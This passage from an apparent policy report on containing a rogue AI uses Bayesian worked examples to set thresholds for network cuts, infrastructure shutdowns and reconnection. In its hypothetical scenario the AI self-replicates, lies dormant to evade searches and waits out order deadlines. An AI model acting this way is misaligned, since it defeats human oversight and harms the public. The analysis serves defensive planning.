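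That is above the 40% threshold for cutting the national network. The cut would prevent 250 units of harm on average and cause 200. Investigators are also trying to seize one of the outside machines, so the official has a reason to wait. By the earlier comparison, waiting for a conclusive result is better as long as the chance of successful containment stays above 0.3. But the data are still spreading and the search could take days, so the official orders the cut.

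The next day, investigators seize a machine and find a working copy of the model, with no sign that anyone has been giving it orders. They would expect to find this in 60% of real cases and 2% of others, a likelihood ratio of 30, so the probability rises from 50% to 97%. If they had found nothing, the probability would have fallen to 29%, and the official would have had good reason to reconnect the country.

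At 97% confidence, shutting down infrastructure is better than doing nothing only if it has at least a 62% chance of working. But the network is already disconnected, and that alone has a 50% chance of working. If a power shutdown would raise the total harm from 200 units to 600, the extra 400 units are justified only if the overall chance of success rises to at least 91%.

Evidence for either figure would be hard to find. Barnett and colleagues do not know whether it is technically possible to shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers, and they mention cutting parts of the electrical grid only as a subject for further research. Cutting power would be most likely to work against a system in a few data centres, and officials could switch those off without cutting power to the rest of the grid.

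The result also depends on the network evidence being independent of the alert. If the operator had only repeated the developer's list of suspicious connections, which came from the same log as the alert, its report would add no evidence. If the operator had checked part of the list against its own records, the report might have a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 20.

| | Independent report | Partly dependent | Wholly dependent |
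|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the alert | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After the network report | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| After the recovered copy | 97% | 86% | 60% |
| Chance of success that would make an infrastructure shutdown better than nothing | 62% | 70% | 100% |

In the two dependent cases, the official should not cut the network until investigators find the copy. Even then, if the report is wholly dependent, an infrastructure shutdown would be justified only if it were certain to work. The official should therefore ask where the operator got its information before asking how alarming that information is.

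The starting estimate also affects the result. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same independent evidence would give probabilities of 0.5%, 9% and 75%, so again only the recovered copy could justify the network cut. Advisers should therefore settle on a starting estimate before an emergency, when they have no particular decision to defend.

### What to require for each measure

The table turns the worked incident into a possible standing rule. The number of channels and the time limits are examples that a government would have to adjust to its own networks and laws.

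| Measure | What advisers must show | Independent channels | Who approves | When approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one run | An alert above a preset limit | One | Nobody, because the pause is automatic | When staff have reviewed the alert |
| Isolating one facility | A specific sign that points to the facility, such as a log entry or a connection | One | The operator's security staff | After three days |
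| Cutting the national network | A probability above 40%, spread beyond the isolated facilities, and a system that needs the network | Two, including one that does not rely on the suspect machines' own records | The head of government | After 24 hours |
| Shutting down infrastructure | Near certainty, failure of milder measures, and enough extra chance of success to outweigh the extra harm | Three, including a copy that investigators have examined | The head of government and a second senior official, with advice from grid engineers | After 12 hours |

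Counting channels protects against a shared error, but it cannot replace an estimate of the probability. Three independent channels, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to less than 3%.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Officials would need practice as well, because someone who first hears of a likelihood ratio during an emergency will probably rely on whichever adviser sounds most certain.

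The most harmful measures have shorter time limits because each extra day does more harm. When an approval expires, the approver would have to examine new evidence and decide again. By contrast, the draft AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. Congress gives emergency orders no expiry date and sets no test for lifting them.

An expiry date conflicts with Gruetzemacher's rule that each step should stay in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. If officials could not agree on a renewal, the country would reconnect while the system might still be running. An AI system that knew the deadline could wait for it. His rule is better for an isolated facility, which should stay isolated while officials argue because this does little harm. For a national network, the disconnection should end unless someone renews it, because otherwise a government could cause enormous harm by failing to decide.

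### Proving that nothing is left

Before lifting a measure, investigators must also verify that no working copy remains. Gruetzemacher warns that if they are wrong, conditions return to what they were before containment.

A dormant copy is just a set of stored files that uses no processing power and sends no traffic, so it produces almost none of the signs that led investigators to the active copies. A search that finds 99% of running copies might therefore find very few dormant ones. The system Gruetzemacher imagines hiding on consumer devices would also have learned from its first failure. He expects a contained system would probably keep quiet, and people would then be very tempted to restore the infrastructure.

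A clean search is the same kind of evidence as silence from a monitor, so its value depends on the detection rate. If the search never raises a false alarm:

**odds that a copy remains after a clean search = odds before × (1 − detection rate)**

Suppose investigators have removed every copy they know about and think there is a 50% chance that one more remains.

| Clean searches in a row | Chance that a copy remains, if each search detects 60% | If each search detects 10% |
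|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 47% |
| 3 | 6% | 42% |
| 5 | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 26% |

A report of ten clean searches could mean that the threat is almost certainly gone or that it has a one in four chance of coming back.

Investigators can measure a search's detection rate by hiding harmless test files and counting how many it finds. If it finds all 20, the true rate could still be as low as about 86% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The test files also have to resemble what a real system would leave behind, and nobody knows exactly what that is.

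The table assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the copy, but repeated searches may share a blind spot. If every search misses the same 10% of the places where a copy could be hiding, the chance that one remains can't fall below about 9%, however many searches find nothing. A different method, such as examining storage directly instead of scanning devices over the network, would then be more useful than another hundred repetitions.

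Reconnecting one region first, under close monitoring, is another way to test whether any copies remain. A copy that restarts as soon as conditions improve might be detected while it can still reach only a few machines. The test would miss a copy that waits until the whole country is back online, so a first week with no sign of activity is only modest evidence that none remain.

### An order that nobody can end

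How much proof to demand before reconnecting depends on the harm that the disconnection does in the meantime. Suppose the network cut does 40 units of harm a day and investigators complete one search a day. If a surviving copy would do 1,000 units of harm after reconnection, another day of searching is worthwhile when:

**chance that a copy remains × detection rate × 1,000 > 40**

With a 60% detection rate, the official should reconnect after three clean searches. The chance that a copy remains is then 6%, and another search would prevent only 36 units of harm on average. With a 10% detection rate, the official should reconnect after four, even though the chance is still about 40%. Staying disconnected would not solve the problem, because the searches are too poor to justify the burden they put on the country. The official would need a better search or another way to limit the harm a surviving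 copy could do.

An official who insists on near proof that no copies remain might never reconnect the network. Suppose officials wait until the chance of a remaining copy falls to about 1%. With a 60% daily detection rate, this takes five days and does 200 units of harm, the figure used for the network cut throughout this report. With a 10% rate, it takes 44 days and does 1,760 units. That is more harm than the AI system would have done if left alone, so the cut would not have been justified even if officials had been certain the system existed.

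A measure that officials can lift only on proof that the AI system is absent is not reversible in practice, even if engineers could reconnect every cable in an hour. Officials should set the condition for lifting a measure when they order it, because that condition determines how long the measure will last and so how much harm it will do. Advisers who ask for a national disconnection should state what search would allow it to end, how well that search works and how long it would take.

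Settling this beforehand also protects the official from a bias towards delay. Everyone will know who decided to reconnect the country if the system returns, but the extra deaths and bankruptcies from staying disconnected two weeks too long will be much harder to trace to one person.

### Which measures to leave in force

Gruetzemacher notes that people could avoid the search by leaving some measures in place indefinitely. In his example, power returns but networks and consumer devices stay disconnected, which might keep the AI system contained. If officials had shut down the power but not the networks, they might disable the networks before turning the power back on. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. He doubts that anyone would pursue either option unless the incident had come close to an existential catastrophe.

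He is surely right about a whole country, but replacing equipment could make sense on a small scale. Replacing a few hundred suspect machines in one data centre might cost less than another week of isolation, and nobody would then have to prove that the old machines' storage was clean.

The better candidates for lasting measures make a surviving copy less dangerous without cutting anyone off. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites could verify their customers' identities, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computers, move money or hire people. They also suggest public campaigns to discourage people from helping one. Stix and colleagues would limit every AI system's permissions to what its task requires, whether or not there has been an incident.

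In the last example, if such lasting measures cut the harm that a surviving copy could do from 1,000 units to 300, the official whose search was poor could reconnect the country immediately, without waiting for investigators to search further. Another day of searching would prevent only 15 units of harm and cause 40.

Identity checks exclude people without documents and make anonymous work harder, and a government could use its emergency powers for other purposes. Gruetzemacher himself considers a recovery inadequate if it concentrates power or closes off future choices. Each lasting measure should therefore end on a fixed date unless a legislature renews it, because investigators may never be able to show that the last copy is gone.
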